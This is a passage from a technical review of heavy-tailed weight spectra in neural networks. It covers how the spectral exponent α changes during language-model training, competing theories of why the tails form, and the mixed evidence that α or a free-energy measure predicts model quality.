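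Most of the change in α came in roughly the first 20% of training, or about 600 million tokens. After that, the estimates were stable enough that updates to the layers' learning rates could stop with little loss in final performance. The learning rate was still rising to its peak during the first half of that early period, so its rise overlapped with the fast change in α.

From the first step to about step 5,200, the attention matrices had lower exponents than the feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately. The exponents of the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, stayed high throughout. The query and key matrices had the heaviest tails. In *AlphaDecay*, He, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025) found the same order in a 135-million-parameter model trained on a different web corpus. They also plotted the singular values of all 40 layers of LLaMA-2-13B, a fully trained model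 about a hundred times larger, and the query and key matrices again had heavier tails than the feed-forward matrices.

Part of this order comes from aspect-ratio bias. In the 135-million-parameter model, the attention matrices are square, 768 by 768, while the feed-forward matrices are 768 by 2,048. Without training, the half-spectrum Hill estimate is about 3.0 for the feed-forward shape and 2.1 for the attention shape. This difference helps explain why the order held from the first step.

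The query and key matrices have heavier tails than the value matrix and the output matrix, which writes the result of attention back into the model's main stream of information. All four are the same size, so this difference comes from training, not shape. Attention and feed-forward matrices do differ in shape, so comparing them requires a correction such as FARMS before anyone can say how much of the gap is learned.

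In the ordinary training run, the value matrix had a final α of 2.01, only about 0.1 below that of an untrained square matrix. The translation model's α fell much further, from 9.92 to 2.44, but those fits used a searched cutoff. Curves fitted with and without a searched cutoff can show a spectrum changing at the same time, but not by the same amount.

α also depends on more than the number of steps. When *One LR Doesn't Fit All* gave each layer its own learning rate, the value matrix finished at 1.68 instead of 2.01, and every type of matrix had a lower α than in the ordinary run. Both runs had the same number of tokens. If α is a clock, the training settings change how fast it runs, and a comparison of α between two models has to allow for that.

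### Heavy-tailed entries are not heavy-tailed spectra

A matrix can be heavy-tailed in two senses. Its entries may include more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, or its spectrum may have a long tail of large eigenvalues. Either can occur without the other. If every row of a matrix is a multiple of the same Gaussian vector, the entries may all be unremarkable, but the matrix has one very large eigenvalue. The logistic distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian but a finite variance, so the spectrum of a large matrix of independent logistic entries still follows the Marchenko–Pastur law.

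*Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, reported both kinds of measurement for Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. It used 142 checkpoints per model, 1,000 steps apart. It described the shapes from plots and did not fit α, so its findings show when the shapes changed but not by how much.

| Matrix | Distribution of entries | Spectrum |
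|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Gaussian to roughly logistic within the first few thousand steps | Power-law shape by the first checkpoint, then little change |
| Query, key and value (stored together) | Gaussian to roughly logistic near step 20,000 | Some layers develop large outliers, which keep growing late in training |
| Attention output | Mostly Gaussian throughout | Close to that of a random matrix throughout |

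The feed-forward spectra had taken their lasting form within 1,000 steps, under 1% of training, which is the clearest evidence that the change happens early. Li found that the previous-token head formed between steps 512 and 1,000 in two Pythia models, but the checkpoints used for the spectra are too far apart to show whether the spectrum changed before or after that.

The feed-forward weight entries kept changing for several thousand steps after the spectrum had settled, and they never fitted a power law well. A sudden shift in a histogram of weights is therefore not evidence of a sudden shift in α.

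In a follow-up post, Conjecture fitted Gaussian and logistic distributions to the weights in a middle layer of the 800-million-parameter model, drew random matrices of the same shape from each, and computed their singular values. The real query–key–value and feed-forward matrices had many more singular values near zero than the random ones, and a much longer tail. This pattern formed rapidly at the start of training and then largely persisted. It suggests that the tail comes from how the weights are arranged rather than from their overall spread. A shuffled copy of each real matrix would have been a stricter baseline, because it would keep the outliers that neither fitted distribution produces.

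Depth also mattered in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. In later layers, the matrices that write results back, such as the attention output, looked more random, while the matrices that read information in stayed about the same or had even heavier tails. Averaging α over a whole model hides this difference.

Pythia's attention output matrices looked nearly random, while those in the LLaMA-style model had lower estimated exponents than its feed-forward matrices, and so appeared heavier-tailed. Both findings can be true because attention output matrices are square, and a nearly random square matrix would still get a Hill estimate near 2.1, lower than that of an untrained feed-forward matrix.

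The outliers in the query, key and value weights are the main exception to the early fall. They developed throughout training, but only in some layers, and those layers differed between model sizes. The location test requires growth confined to certain layers, but Conjecture didn't connect any of these layers to a mechanism. The abrupt change near step 20,000 is also a doubtful marker. Conjecture suspected the learning-rate schedule as one possible cause, and in the 1.3-billion-parameter model the query–key–value weight norms shifted much more sharply when the training data had been deduplicated.

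### Where the power law stops fitting

In *Diffract* (2026), Borodin, Krylova and colleagues tracked the exponent far beyond its early fall in OLMo 2, an openly released family of language models. They trained the 1-billion-parameter version from scratch with token budgets of 20, 100 and 400 billion. They also analysed released models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens.

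They examined each attention head separately. In the smallest model, one head's query matrix is 2,048 by 128, so it has at most 128 nonzero singular values. Before training, these all lay within about 25% of their midpoint. After 20 billion tokens, a power-law tail had begun to form, as HTSR predicts. From 100 billion tokens on, the spectra had outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power law describes. The released models of every size had the same kind of structure.

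An exponent fitted to such a spectrum depends heavily on where the peaks lie relative to the cutoff. Suppose 40 eigenvalues are bunched at 1.2 and the next two are at 1 and 0.5. With the cutoff at 1, the maximum-likelihood formula gives an α of about 6.6. Lowering the cutoff by one eigenvalue, to 0.5, gives about 2.2. An α of 6.6 would suggest that the layer is almost random, while 2.2 would suggest that it is nearly ideal.

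By contrast, the spectra of the feed-forward matrices in this family stayed close to a power law at every token budget, and the tail had already formed after 20 billion tokens. However, as measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the fit got worse as the budget grew, even though the models improved.

Two measures of the weights' overall size, the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared singular values), peaked at around 100 billion tokens in the 1-billion-parameter model and then declined. Conjecture had seen a similar peak in Pythia's feed-forward weights, between steps 20,000 and 40,000. Late in training, a shrinking norm can distort a fit that uses a fixed absolute cutoff, though it doesn't by itself imply a rising α.

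The OLMo 2 models trained on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens came from separate runs, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, and the 400-billion-token run repeated a 100-billion-token sample. The departure from a power law appeared between the 20- and 100-billion-token budgets, but these runs can't show whether it would arise gradually or suddenly within a single run. All the models share an architecture and an optimizer, so Borodin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the OLMo family.

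These departures are compatible with the smooth curves from the LLaMA-style model. That model was trained on only 3 billion tokens, far fewer than the smallest OLMo 2 budget. Its exponents also came from whole attention matrices, which can obscure the peaks of individual heads.

### Learning without movement in the spectrum

Borodin and colleagues then trained the models further on specialized text, including mathematics, instructions and code. For the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models, this second stage generally used 20 billion tokens and a learning rate that fell from a low starting value to zero. The models improved at mathematics, but their singular values hardly changed. The training mainly changed the singular vectors, the input and output directions that go with those values, and it changed those near the peaks of the spectrum most.

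Borodin and colleagues tested whether the small changes in the singular values mattered. They took the 1-billion-parameter models that had been trained on mathematics and restored the singular values from before that training, keeping the new directions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, did not change. An exponent computed from the restored singular values would exactly match the earlier model's, even though the model had acquired a new ability. A flat α curve therefore doesn't show that learning has stopped, at least in this late, low-learning-rate stage.

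A second experiment showed how little the exponent α constrains a model's behaviour. Borodin and colleagues kept each matrix's singular values and directions but randomly reassigned which value went with which direction. Shuffling all the values reduced the model's quality almost to zero, while shuffling only those in the bulk did no significant harm. Neither shuffle changes the set of singular values, so α stays the same. The large singular values clearly matter, but only when paired with their original directions.

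The power-law fit also did poorly at locating the heads that had learned mathematics. Borodin and colleagues ranked the heads in different ways, then returned them to their earlier state one at a time, following each ranking forward and in reverse. They scored each ranking by the area between the two accuracy curves, which should be about 0 for a random order. On the 1-billion-parameter model, ranking heads by the effect of reverting each one individually scored 19.1, while ranking them by how poorly a power law fitted them scored only 0.9. Ranking them by how far their singular vectors had turned during mathematical training, compared with further training on ordinary text, scored 11.7.

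## Why do the tails grow heavier?

A weight spectrum could become heavy-tailed because the optimizer takes large steps, because small batches make its updates noisy, or because the model's structure limits which patterns the weights can form. Each explanation has a mathematical theory behind it, and each implies that the tail grows heavier at a different time in training. None of them requires the model to form a particular mechanism, such as an induction head.

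### Large steps turn a spike into a tail

Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, removed gradient noise altogether by computing every update from the whole training set. A fixed function, the "teacher", generated the labels. Each input x was a vector of 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers, with the label

y = log(1 + e^(β·x)) + noise,

where β is a fixed unit vector. The label therefore depends on the input through a single direction. The "student" network multiplied x by a 1,500-by-1,000 matrix W, applied a tanh function to each result, and combined them into one output. Kothapalli and colleagues trained only W, starting from random Gaussian entries, and then refitted the output weights on fresh data.

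The first gradient is almost a rank-one matrix, so it changes W along one pair of input and output directions. The optimizer determines the size of that change. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η. The gradient's entries are tiny here, so a spike appeared only at η = 2,000. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, divides each entry by a running estimate of its size. On the first step this leaves little more than the sign of each entry, so every weight moves by the same amount, 3.16η in this version of Adam.

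In simulations, the largest singular value of that first Adam update was about 2.6η times the square root of the number of weights, or about 3,200η for this layer. A new direction needs a singular value above about 35 to separate from the random bulk. The update is far above the threshold at η = 1 but only about 32 at η = 0.01, which fits the observed spectra:

| Adam learning rate | Spectrum after one step | Heavy tail present at |
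|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spike | Step 10 |
| 0.2 | Spike | Step 50 |
| 0.1 | Spike | Step 10,000 |
| 0.01 | No spike | Step 1,000,000 |

At η = 0.1, the published spectra have a gap between steps 100 and 10,000, so the tail may have formed much earlier than the table suggests.

In the run at η = 0.2, the spike appeared at step 1, the bulk started to lose its sharp edge at step 5, and a tail had begun to form by step 50. Kothapalli and colleagues also compared the singular vectors of W with those of each update. At η = 1, the top directions matched almost perfectly after the first step, but by step 10 the overlap had spread across many directions. They interpret this as the spike diffusing into the bulk. Their theorem covers only the first step, so the evidence for this merging is empirical.

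*Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) proves that Adam's update rule can't guarantee the merging by itself. If every gradient is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix, every Adam update also has rank one (up to a negligible correction), so the spike can't spread. For it to spread, the gradients have to change direction during training. A companion paper, *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (Liu, 2026), derives the spreading in a simplified model with Gaussian data, but assumes that the edge of the bulk already follows a power law in rank after the first spike. The theorem then carries this power law over to the weights, so it doesn't fully explain where the power law comes from.

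Liu also measured how long the tail takes to appear, using 330 full-batch runs on the same kind of task with 200, 500 or 1,000 inputs. A run counted as heavy-tailed once its Hill exponent was between 1.4 and 3.0 and it met three further conditions, which help to exclude spectra with one dominant spike. Among Adam runs that reached this point, the waiting time roughly followed

onset step ≈ C · Δ^(−0.63) · d^(0.77),

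where C is a constant, d is the number of inputs and Δ is the distance from the edge of the bulk to the largest eigenvalue after the first step. Doubling the gap brings the onset forward by about 35%, and doubling the number of inputs delays it by about 71%. The formula accounts for 68% of the variation. Many runs with small gaps never developed a tail in the time allowed. Liu fitted a second model that counted them as "later than the last step" instead of discarding them, and it also favoured including the number of inputs.

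If large steps cause the heavy tail, it should appear early in training, and earlier at higher learning rates. It can appear before the network has learned the task. Kothapalli and colleagues saw heavy tails well before the training loss was low, including in two standard image classifiers after ten full-batch Adam steps. The early change in Pythia's feed-forward spectra is consistent with this timing.

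In the teacher–student task, the student has only one direction to learn, yet the tail extends over many eigenvalues. A heavy tail is therefore not evidence that a layer has learned many separate features.

### Noisy batches multiply the weights

Ordinary training uses a small random batch for each update, and the resulting noise can produce power laws by itself. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, start from linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each update has the form

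W_(k+1) = A_k W_k + B_k,

where W_k holds the weights after k steps, and A_k and B_k depend on the batch. With a single weight w and a learning rate γ, the update is

w_(k+1) = (1 − γ · mean of x²) · w_k + γ · mean of xy,

with both means taken over the batch. The noise in the second term adds to the weight, while the noise in the first multiplies it. On most batches the multiplying factor is smaller than 1 in size, which keeps the weight under control. A batch with unusually large inputs can push the factor's size above 1, and several such batches in a row make the weight grow geometrically.

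In the long run, the probability that |w| exceeds a large value t falls as t^(−a), even if the data aren't heavy-tailed. The exponent a is the positive number for which the average of |A|^a equals 1. Suppose the factor A is 2 on a quarter of the batches and ½ on the others. Then 2^a/4 + 3/(4 · 2^a) = 1, which gives 2^a = 3 and a ≈ 1.6. If the factor is 2 on only a tenth of the batches, a rises to about 3.2 and extreme weights become much rarer.

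Larger batches average out extreme inputs, so they should make the tail lighter. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) proves that the tail exponent *a* always rises with batch size when the data are one-dimensional and Gaussian. Hodgkinson and Mahoney also expect larger steps and more varied data to make the tail heavier, and suggest that momentum and Adam can suppress heavy tails.

The power law describes the distribution that the weights settle into after many steps at a constant learning rate. The tail should therefore build up gradually and become lighter when the learning rate falls. It should also be absent when every update uses the full dataset, but Kothapalli and colleagues found heavy-tailed spectra in that case. Batch noise may therefore add to a heavy tail, but it isn't necessary for one to form.

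A more basic problem is that a describes the weights, whereas α describes the eigenvalues of the matrix they form. Independent entries with a heavy enough tail produce a heavy-tailed spectrum, but trained networks, including Pythia, generally don't have such entries. Hodgkinson and Mahoney left the extension to spectra for future work. Five years later, in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, they and Zhichao Wang rejected the existing version of this theory for weight matrices because it predicts heavy-tailed entries. They left open whether a similar recursion could act directly on the spectrum. The LessWrong forum post *Power laws in NNs* argues that light-tailed entries with a power-law spectrum imply many small correlations between weights.

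### Structure in the model weakens eigenvalue repulsion

The theory behind the HTMP family doesn't follow the optimizer step by step. It treats a trained network as a random draw from a distribution that balances low loss against staying close to the initial distribution. If π is the initial distribution of some parameters and L is the loss, training selects the distribution q that minimizes

(average of L under q) + T · KL(q‖π).

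KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from π, and T is a temperature. The solution is q ∝ π · e^(−L/T), which stays near π at high temperature and concentrates on parameters with low loss as the temperature falls.

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* applies this rule to both the coefficients of the last layer and the features Φ, which are the activations that layer receives. The derivation has four steps.

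1. Hold the features fixed and fit the coefficients at temperature T₁. The minimum is −T₁ log Z(Φ), where Z(Φ) is the average of e^(−L/T₁) over the coefficients' initial distribution. Z is large when many settings of the coefficients fit the data well.
2. Use that minimum as the loss for the features, and fit them at temperature T₂. This gives q(Φ) ∝ Z(Φ)^(T₁/T₂) · π(Φ), which favours features that make the last layer easy to fit.
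3. For squared error, Z has an explicit formula. Let M be ΦΦᵀ after a rescaling and a small shift. Its density is proportional to (det M)^(−b) · exp(−c · tr(ΣM⁻¹)) · π(M), where Σ comes from the labels and the constants b and c depend on the ratio of the temperatures.
4. Rewrite M in terms of its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. If the eigenvectors can point anywhere, every pair of eigenvalues repels, as in an ordinary random matrix. If the model's structure restricts them, many pairs stop repelling. The HTMP family approximates this by weakening the repulsion equally for every pair.

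The last-layer weights that best fit the labels depend on the inverse of M, and under the theory's assumptions their spectrum follows the heavy-tailed HTMP law. The derivation does not require heavy-tailed entries, which is its main advantage over the multiplicative-noise explanation.

The paper assumes the general form of the formula in step 3 and supports it with derivations for particular feature matrices. The result for weights concerns the last layer, while most measurements of α come from hidden layers. It also assumes the weakened repulsion at the outset. The theory implies that the spectrum changes smoothly from its initial to its final form during training as the temperatures fall, but it doesn't predict the training step at which the tail should appear.

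The heavy tail may come partly from the data. Images and text often have power-law covariance spectra, which a network could inherit. The data can't be the only cause, because different architectures trained on the same dataset have different exponents. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* therefore treats correlated data as one of three causes, alongside lower temperatures and restricted eigenvectors.

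Researchers haven't agreed on an explanation. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) models training as the random evolution of a matrix under SGD, but still describes the dynamical origin of structure in weight spectra as an open problem.

### The exponent on a fixed task

Batch size changes the spectrum even when the training loss is almost the same. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* reports results for the small version of AlexNet, trained to a loss below 0.01 at each of six batch sizes. At batch sizes of 1,000, 800 and 250, the Marchenko–Pastur law fitted the layer's spectrum, apart from any spikes. At 100, 50 and 5, fitting the spectrum required HTMP densities with κ = 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001 respectively, where a smaller κ means weaker repulsion. These runs may still have learned different functions,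 because networks with similarly low training loss can perform differently on new data. In Martin and Mahoney's similar experiment, test accuracy rose as the batch size fell.

In a small experiment on learning rates, Liu trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network to classify 8-by-8 images of digits, using full-batch Adam for up to 40 steps. The table gives the final Hill exponent of one layer and the test accuracy, each averaged over two seeds.

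| Learning rate | Fully connected: exponent | Accuracy | Convolutional: exponent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 4.08 | 91.0% | 6.73 | 91.7% |
| 0.01 | 3.56 | 94.9% | 4.87 | 95.0% |
| 0.03 | 2.82 | 95.1% | 3.32 | 95.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.48 | 95.3% | 2.52 | 93.7% |

The fully connected network's exponent was more than 1 lower at a learning rate of 0.1 than at 0.01, but its accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points higher. None of these runs had a spike after the first step, yet all the runs at 0.1 met the criteria for a heavy tail. A heavy tail can evidently form without an immediate spike, though such a spike may speed up the process.

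The optimizer also affects whether the tails grow heavier. In Liu's teacher–student runs, Adam and AdamW (Adam with weight decay) developed heavy tails at similar times. Plain gradient descent and signGD, which updates each weight using only the sign of its gradient, never developed them. Adam's first step is also close to a sign step, so its later behaviour, including the averaging of past gradients, probably helps spread the spike. However, Kothapalli and colleagues saw heavy tails under plain gradient descent after ten steps at a learning rate of η = 2,000. Liu's choice of learning rates or stricter definition of onset may explain the difference.

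Language models trained with Muon provide the clearest evidence that an optimizer can shape the spectrum. Muon takes the running average of past gradients, a matrix with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and sets all its singular values to roughly 1, so the update is close to UVᵀ. Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HTMuon* that this suppresses heavy tails in the weights. Their alternative, HTMuon, raises the singular values to a small power p, usually 0.125, and updates the weights with UΣ^pVᵀ. Setting p = 0 gives Muon, and p = 1 gives SGD with momentum.

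If the k-th singular value of the averaged gradient falls as k^(−s), the update has an exponent of 1 + 1/(2sp). For s = 1, that is 1.5 at p = 1 and 5 at p = 0.125, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. HTMuon's updates are thus only mildly heavy-tailed, but LLaMA-style models trained with it still had a lower α in most layers than those trained with Muon on the same web text. HTMuon also lowered perplexity relative to Muon, from 28.80 to 27.88 at 60 million parameters and from 22.23 to 21.25 at 135 million, but only from 16.81 to 16.79 at 350 million.

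Pang and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the gradient's singular values with a power-law sequence fixed in advance, so that only the directions of the update depended on the data. Compared with Muon, this version lowered α across the layers and improved the models' performance, though they did worse than with HTMuon.

Another of their comparisons, between the optimizers COSMOS and Muon, gives weaker support for a link between α and quality. In an early experiment, COSMOS had both a lower average α and a lower perplexity than Muon. In the later, carefully tuned comparison, COSMOS's perplexities, calculated from the reported differences, were 28.95 and 22.29, slightly worse than Muon's at both model sizes.

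### Can a matched random matrix remove the optimizer's effect?

These experiments show that a drop in α alone does not reveal what a network has learned. A higher learning rate or a different optimizer can cause a similar drop on the same task. The exponent can also stay the same despite a real difference. When Kothapalli and colleagues raised the label noise from 0.3 to 0.7, the losses rose but the spectra looked the same.

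Two networks that compute the same function can have different exponents. Liu gives the example of a linear network with two layers, A followed by B, whose output depends only on the product BA. For any invertible matrix S, replacing A with SA and B with BS⁻¹ leaves the product and the loss unchanged, but it can give A almost any spectrum. The value and output matrices of an attention head can be transformed in the same way, so either matrix could have a different α without changing what the head does.

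However, networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same solution. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), SGD left a single spike in a two-layer network's spectrum, while Adam produced a heavy tail. In another comparison from the paper, one run took a few large Adam steps before switching to SGD, and the other used Adam at a small initial learning rate. The two runs produced different spectra and learned different features. So some of the optimizer's effect on α may reflect a real difference in what the network learned.

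One way to look for the learned part is to compare each trained matrix with a random one of the same size and scale. Liu did this for all 168 attention and feed-forward matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model. The trained matrix had a lower Hill exponent than its Gaussian match in 94% of cases, by 1.56 on average, and some of the largest differences were in the query and key matrices. In the companion paper, Liu compared each matrix with shuffled copies of itself instead, and the upper tails in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-70M were still heavier than those of the copies.

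These comparisons remove the effects of a matrix's shape and overall scale, and shuffling also removes the effect of unusually large individual weights. They are good evidence that training arranged the weights into a heavy-tailed pattern, but they don't remove the optimizer's effect, because the optimizer helps create that arrangement. In the teacher–student experiment, the data determine the direction of the first Adam spike, and the learning rate largely determines its size. Shuffling destroys the whole spike, so we would count all of it as learned structure if we relied on that comparison.

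The prevention test, which compares runs with and without the mechanism, is a better control if both runs share the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and initial weights. The difference between the two α curves then excludes most of the optimizer effects common to both runs. The match can't be perfect with Adam, which rescales each update according to past gradients, because removing the mechanism changes those gradients.

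## Does a falling exponent measure how good the model is?

Two claims link α to model quality. One is that α ranks finished models, so someone can compare two downloaded networks without test data. The other is that α follows a single model's test loss as it trains. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because finished models differ in size, data and training recipe, while checkpoints from one run differ mainly in how long they have trained.

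### Ranking finished models

The main evidence for the ranking claim is a survey of hundreds of public models. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, ran WeightWatcher on the models' weights and compared the results with test accuracies that others had reported. Their main measure was weighted alpha, α̂, which multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and averages over the layers. The table shows how well α̂ and the average of log λ_max alone each ordered four series of image classifiers. It uses Kendall's τ, which is −1 when the model with the lower value is the more accurate one in every pair.

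| Series | Models | τ for α̂ | τ for log λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | −0.89 | −0.79 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The exponent improved the ranking only in ResNet-1K, the one large series. A perfect ranking of four models is also weak evidence, since a random order would be correct one time in 24.

Martin and colleagues note that the plain average of α worked less well across models of different depth but was more useful for spotting a poorly trained model. OpenAI trained the original GPT on deficient data, and some of its layers had an α as high as 12. GPT2-small has the same number of layers but better training data, and none of its exponents exceeded 6. Weighted alpha ranked these two models in the wrong order, at 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for the better GPT2-small. Among the larger GPT-2 models, though, the average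 α hardly changed with size, at 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for extra-large.

The survey's rankings match accuracy less well on newer weights. Wilson and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original weights and found rank correlations of −1.00 between α̂ and accuracy for both the ResNet and DenseNet series. With the weights that the torchvision library offered in May 2026, the correlations weakened to −0.20 and −0.40. The plain α did no better, at +0.40 and −0.20. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers had tuned the newer weights so finely for accuracy that the weights became over-regularized. The exact figures mean little with so few models per series, but the survey's result evidently depended on how people trained networks at the time. Martin and Hinrichs still present the layer averages of α and α̂ as predictors of quality, and acknowledge that averaging implicitly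 treats the layers as statistically independent.

### Reversals when sizes are pooled

A competition on predicting generalization allowed a cleaner test, because its organizers had trained many versions of each network. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed about 150 of these image classifiers. The networks in each group had the same depth but differed in settings such as batch size, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

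One of the contest's two tasks had four groups of models, with 7, 10, 10 and 13 layers. Within each group, a smaller average α went with higher test accuracy. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, a larger average α went with higher accuracy. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

Comparing networks of different depths can reverse the relationship between α and accuracy. Suppose, as a made-up example, that two shallow networks have an α of 3.0 and 2.5 and accuracies of 90% and 92%, while two deep ones have an α of 4.0 and 3.5 and accuracies of 94% and 96%. At either depth, the network with the smaller α is more accurate. Across all four, the two with the largest α are the most accurate, because depth raises both α and accuracy.

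Within the groups, the link between α and accuracy was moderate. Kendall's τ averaged −0.63 on this task and −0.41 on the other, where it was only −0.10 in one group. Martin and Mahoney also excluded layers with an α of 8 or more from the averages, so these figures don't include the layers that looked most random.

They explain the earlier success of weighted alpha (α̂) by arguing that its two parts correct each other. λ_max captures large changes such as depth, and α captures the effect of training settings. Weighted alpha did remove the reversal, but on the other task it had almost no relation to accuracy within most groups, and in one group τ was +0.70, the wrong direction.

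These comparisons at fixed depth are the best evidence that α carries some information about model quality. They don't show whether α helps predict quality once the training settings are known. Smaller batches lowered α and raised accuracy in the AlexNet experiment, so batch size alone could produce a correlation between α and accuracy.

Checkpoints can show a similar reversal when they are grouped by training run instead of depth. α and the test loss may fall together within each run, while the runs with a lower α at any given step perform worse. In Liu's experiment with digit images, for example, the convolutional networks with the lowest exponent were not the most accurate.

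### Changing the exponent by hand

If a smaller α made a network good, changing α directly should change performance. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested this in several ways. They trained 100 fully connected networks to classify handwritten digits. The networks averaged 96.8% test accuracy, and the average α for each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. They then reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. For three of the middle layers, this lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, even though α was often far outside the range from 2 to 6 after the reset.

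Replacing a layer's weights with a fresh random draw, rather than with their starting values, reduced accuracy to about chance. The exponents looked much the same in both cases because both sets of weights come from the same distribution. The rest of the network had adapted to the directions in the original draw, which α doesn't measure.

The layer replacements are not enough to support Mason-Williams and colleagues' conclusion that α and similar measures are unrelated to performance. HTSR describes networks produced by ordinary training, which excludes a network with one layer reset by hand. When the researchers repeated the random replacement in ResNet34, a vision transformer and two GPT-2 models, the average correlation between a layer's new α and the model's performance ranged from −0.134 to 0.006. But each new α came from a random matrix, so the values for a given layer differed mostly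 by chance, and a correlation near zero was to be expected.

In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed every layer's singular values at the start and trained only the input and output directions. They trained ten networks in each of three ranges of α: 2 to 6, 10 to 12, and 18 to 20. Accuracy was about 90% in all three, with no meaningful difference, so that level of performance does not require an α below 6, at least in a small digit classifier. Accuracy was about six points lower than with ordinary training, so the freedom to change the singular values did help.

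The final α also depended on its initial value. Networks that began with an average α above 6 learned the task, and their exponents fell towards the supposedly good range of 2 to 6, but some networks ended outside it and still performed well. An α within that range after training may therefore partly reflect the standard way of initializing weights.

### A free energy from the weights alone

Wilson and colleagues start from Bayesian statistics instead of a power law. They take the quantity Z(Φ) from the theory behind the HTMP family, which is large when many settings of the final layer fit the data, and give the final-layer weights a Gaussian initial distribution, or prior. The negative logarithm of Z is the Bayes free energy, so lower is better. (A related free energy appears in singular learning theory, the source of the local learning coefficient.)

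Computing the free energy normally requires the training data, which enter through the features Φ, the inputs to the final layer. Wilson and colleagues eliminate the need for the data in three steps.

1. Assume that the network reproduces its training targets Y exactly, so that ΦW = Y, and that W is the smallest matrix that does so.
2. Solve for the features, which gives ΦΦᵀ = Y(WᵀW)⁻¹Yᵀ. Apart from the targets, everything the free energy needs to know about the features is now in the weights.
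3. Substitute this into the free energy and drop the terms that depend only on the targets and the training temperature. They cancel when two models share a dataset.

For a final layer with m outputs, the result is

F(W) = (c/2m) · Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) · ln det(WᵀW) + ½ ln(2π/c),

where c is the precision of the prior. A larger c means that the prior expects smaller weights.

The trace of WᵀW is the sum of its eigenvalues, and the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms, so each eigenvalue λ contributes ½(cλ − ln λ) to an average. The trace term penalizes large eigenvalues, and the log-determinant term penalizes eigenvalues close to zero, which belong to directions that the final layer barely uses. The contribution is smallest at λ = 1/c. With c = 1, it is 0.5 at λ = 1, 1.2 at λ = 0.1, and 3.8 at λ = 10.

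Choosing c separately for each matrix to make F as small as possible gives c = 1/(mean eigenvalue). The free energy is then a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues. That ratio is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the formula doesn't reward a heavy tail. If an entire spectrum followed a pure power law, the variable part would be

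½ [ln((α − 1)/(α − 2)) − 1/(α − 1)],

which is 0.04 at α = 4, 0.10 at α = 3 and 0.22 at α = 2.5. A smaller α makes the free energy worse.

Wilson and colleagues reach a compatible result in an appendix. Within the HTMP family, the free energy is lowest in the limit where the spectrum becomes the Marchenko–Pastur law. They argue that a random layer generally can't fit a complex training set, so the best attainable spectrum is the one closest to that law among those that fit. Under this theory, a weight spectrum can carry information about the model's quality, but a heavier tail isn't better in itself.

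The free energy ranked finished models better than α did, with important exceptions. Across torchvision classifiers without dropout before the final layer, excluding vision transformers, its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 (a negative value is expected), compared with +0.58 for α. The free energy's correlation was −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models, but about 9% and 5% of random orderings, respectively, would do at least as well. Model size alone would probably rank both families well.

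For classifiers that use dropout just before the final layer, the overall correlation was 0.00, and within the VGG series it was +0.81, which is the wrong sign. For vision transformers it was +0.14. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the final layer, and that dividing a vision transformer into features and final weights may be too crude. Language models don't meet the first assumption either, because they don't fit their training text exactly.

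### Opposite paths in ResNet50 and Pythia

Wilson and colleagues relate the free energy to the shape of a spectrum by describing the spectrum with the HTMP parameters κ and β. With κ fixed and the smallest eigenvalue close to zero, the free energy depends on the heaviness h = κ/β only through ch/(4γ) − ½ ln h, where γ is again columns over rows. This expression is minimized at an optimal heaviness of h* = 2γ/c. Since h is 2γ times the mean eigenvalue, the optimum is a mean eigenvalue of 1/c, which α doesn't measure. With h held at this optimum, the free energy falls as κ rises.

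Wilson and colleagues then tracked these parameters during training. They trained ResNet50 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes, and analysed the public checkpoints of Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B. The parameters behaved in opposite ways in ResNet50 and the Pythia models.

| | ResNet50 | Pythia-1B and 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights analysed | Final layer for CIFAR-100, a third-layer convolution for CIFAR-10 | Final layer |
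| κ | Roughly constant | Rises |
| κ/β | Falls through the optimum | Reaches the optimum early and stays near it |
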